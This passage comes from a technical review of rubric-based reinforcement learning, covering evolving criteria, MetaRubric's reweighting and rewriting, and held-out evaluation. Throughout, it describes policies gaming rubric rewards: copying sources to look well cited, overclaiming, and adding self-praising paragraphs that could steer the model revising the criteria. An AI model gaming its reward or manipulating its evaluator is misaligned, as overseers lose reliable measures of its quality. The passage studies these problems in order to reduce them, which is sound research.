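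At each step, GPT-4.1 reads all the agent's responses to a prompt, along with the searches behind them, and writes two kinds of new criteria. Positive ones reward useful information or strengths that the rubric doesn't yet cover. Negative ones penalise bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make the citations look accurate. The program then drops any added criterion on which all the responses score the same, and keeps a limited number of those with the most varied scores.

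The writer of the criteria has an advantage over the agent because it has the results of several searches, while each response draws on only one. A fact found in one search can become a criterion for judging the other responses.

Success here meant higher scores on established tests with criteria that people had written or checked. Without the evolving criteria, the average score was up to 2 points lower, and the difference grew as training continued. The full training run raised the average over four tests from 53.9 to 65.6, so the evolving criteria account for a modest part of the total improvement. In a separate comparison of fixed rubrics, the average was higher when a model searched before writing the criteria (56.7) than when it wrote them from memory (55.6).

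Shao and colleagues also found that a higher training reward didn't always bring higher test scores. They don't report a stronger judge's verdicts on the training criteria, so their results don't show how much the negative criteria reduced gaming.

Keeping the criteria on which responses differ most could even encourage gaming. Yang, Guo and colleagues tested a version of a related method, POW3R, which gives such criteria more weight. The stronger judge's score averaged 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for ordinary training, and the overclaimed share was 42.2%, compared with 40.4%. They suggest that responses may differ most on the criteria the policy is learning to game. These differences are small and come from single runs, and POW3R weights criteria rather than selecting them.

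This method also can't correct a habit while every response shares it. If all the responses copy their sources, they all get the same score on a criterion against copying, so the program discards that criterion. The agent can learn to stop copying only after at least one response doesn't copy.

### Rewriting and reweighting criteria after errors

Fan and Yoon revise the criteria already in the rubric. Their method, MetaRubric, divides training into stages and keeps the rubric unchanged within each one. After a stage, it gives more weight to the groups of criteria that the policy fails most often:

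$$\tau_g \leftarrow \tau_g + \eta\,(L_g - \bar{L})$$

Here $L_g$ is the failure rate for group *g*, $\bar{L}$ is the average failure rate, and η sets the size of the change. Each criterion's weight is its basic weight multiplied by $e^{\tau_g}$, within limits so that a minor requirement can't outweigh an essential one.

A model also rewrites criteria whose wording has let poor responses pass. In the stent example, "considers the patient's location" could become "asks for the patient's location", so that a remark about regional differences no longer earns credit. The program accepts a new wording only if it brings the verdicts closer to those of a reference panel on responses set aside for this check. A separate review must also confirm that the requirement hasn't changed. During one training run, this process revised 45.2% of the HealthBench criteria.

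MetaRubric also changes the judging. The judge scores whether the response satisfies a criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest of the three scores counts.

One of the tests, PubMedQA, has known answers of yes, no or maybe, so a response can't raise its score there by persuading a judge. MetaRubric beat ordinary training with a fixed rubric on all three models, by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 points. The margins were much smaller against the best of three other training algorithms, which came within 1.8, 0.2 and 1.2 points of MetaRubric.

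On the accuracy part of HealthBench-Hard, with GPT-5.5 as the judge, Fan and Yoon also tested which parts of the method mattered for Qwen3-4B:

| Training | Accuracy score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 8.83 |
| Ordinary training with a fixed rubric | 10.56 |
| MetaRubric with wording and weights frozen | 9.85 |
| MetaRubric's final rubric, used from the start without further changes | 9.04 |
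| Full MetaRubric | 13.02 |

Freezing the rubric lowered the score by 3.17 points, which supports changing it during training. The final rubric helped little by itself, perhaps because its wording and weights suited the errors of an already trained policy. But each figure comes from one run, and the frozen version scored below ordinary training even though it kept MetaRubric's other additions. Either those additions lower the score when the rubric isn't revised, or differences of this size are partly due to chance.

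### How revision can go wrong

A model that revises criteria can leave out the same things as the model that wrote them. In RubricBench, two rounds of revision barely changed how well model-written criteria worked, while criteria from human experts worked much better. If neither the policy nor the reviser has learned that a medicine is unsafe in pregnancy, comparing responses won't reveal the danger.

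A weak model may still be useful for revising criteria. When Shao and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, the model their agent started from, to both judge responses and write criteria, the agent's average test score rose from 53.9 to 58.3 after 1,000 steps. With the GPT models it rose to 59.6. The 53.9 is the agent's score before reinforcement learning, so the gain doesn't show that Qwen's revisions were better than leaving the criteria unchanged.

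The policy can also influence the reviser. In Online Rubrics Elicitation, the new criteria help score the same responses that prompted them. Suppose one response ends with a confident paragraph about how carefully the policy checked its sources. The reviser may mistake this for a strength and write a criterion that rewards describing the checks. That response then scores higher, and training makes such paragraphs more common. DRPO avoids this by choosing its aspects before the judge sees any response, but a reviser that never reads the responses can't notice new ways of gaming the criteria.

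None of these studies tested whether a policy learns to steer the reviser over a long training run. Shan and Shao list the feedback loop between policy and rubric as a risk of such methods, along with criteria that drift from their original purpose. MetaRubric's checks on new wording address the drift, but they also rule out new requirements that the original rubric should have had.

### Why a separate fixed test is still needed

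Scores from different lists of criteria are hard to compare, so changing the criteria during training makes it hard to compare scores from different stages. A score may fall only because the reviser added harder criteria, or rise only because it made the criteria easier.

*Writer-R1* (2026) keeps each prompt's rubric unchanged throughout training so that responses are always assessed on the same basis, but this means the rubric can't be adapted to new behaviour. A developer can change the training criteria and still have a consistent measure by keeping a separate test that never changes.

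The developer should choose the test's prompts, criteria and judge before training, and use them to evaluate responses saved at every stage, including those from the original model. Of these studies, the two-judge comparison in *Rubric Dropout* comes closest to this, because it evaluated the policy throughout training, with prompts and criteria that the reward didn't use. It also included runs without dropout, which showed how much of the change came from the method.

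Held-out criteria can also have gaps, so the test should include comparisons without a rubric. In the main experiments discussed here, models judged the open-ended answers. People could check a sample of those answers for faults that all the model judges miss. Such checks matter even if the revised criteria work well because, as Wang and colleagues point out, methods that reduce gaming don't detect it.

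Teams must also avoid using the test to make decisions during training. If a team accepts a revision whenever the test score rises, or keeps whichever version of the policy scores highest, the test gradually becomes another target. If the team needs a score for those decisions, it can use one set of held-out criteria during training and save another for a single final check.
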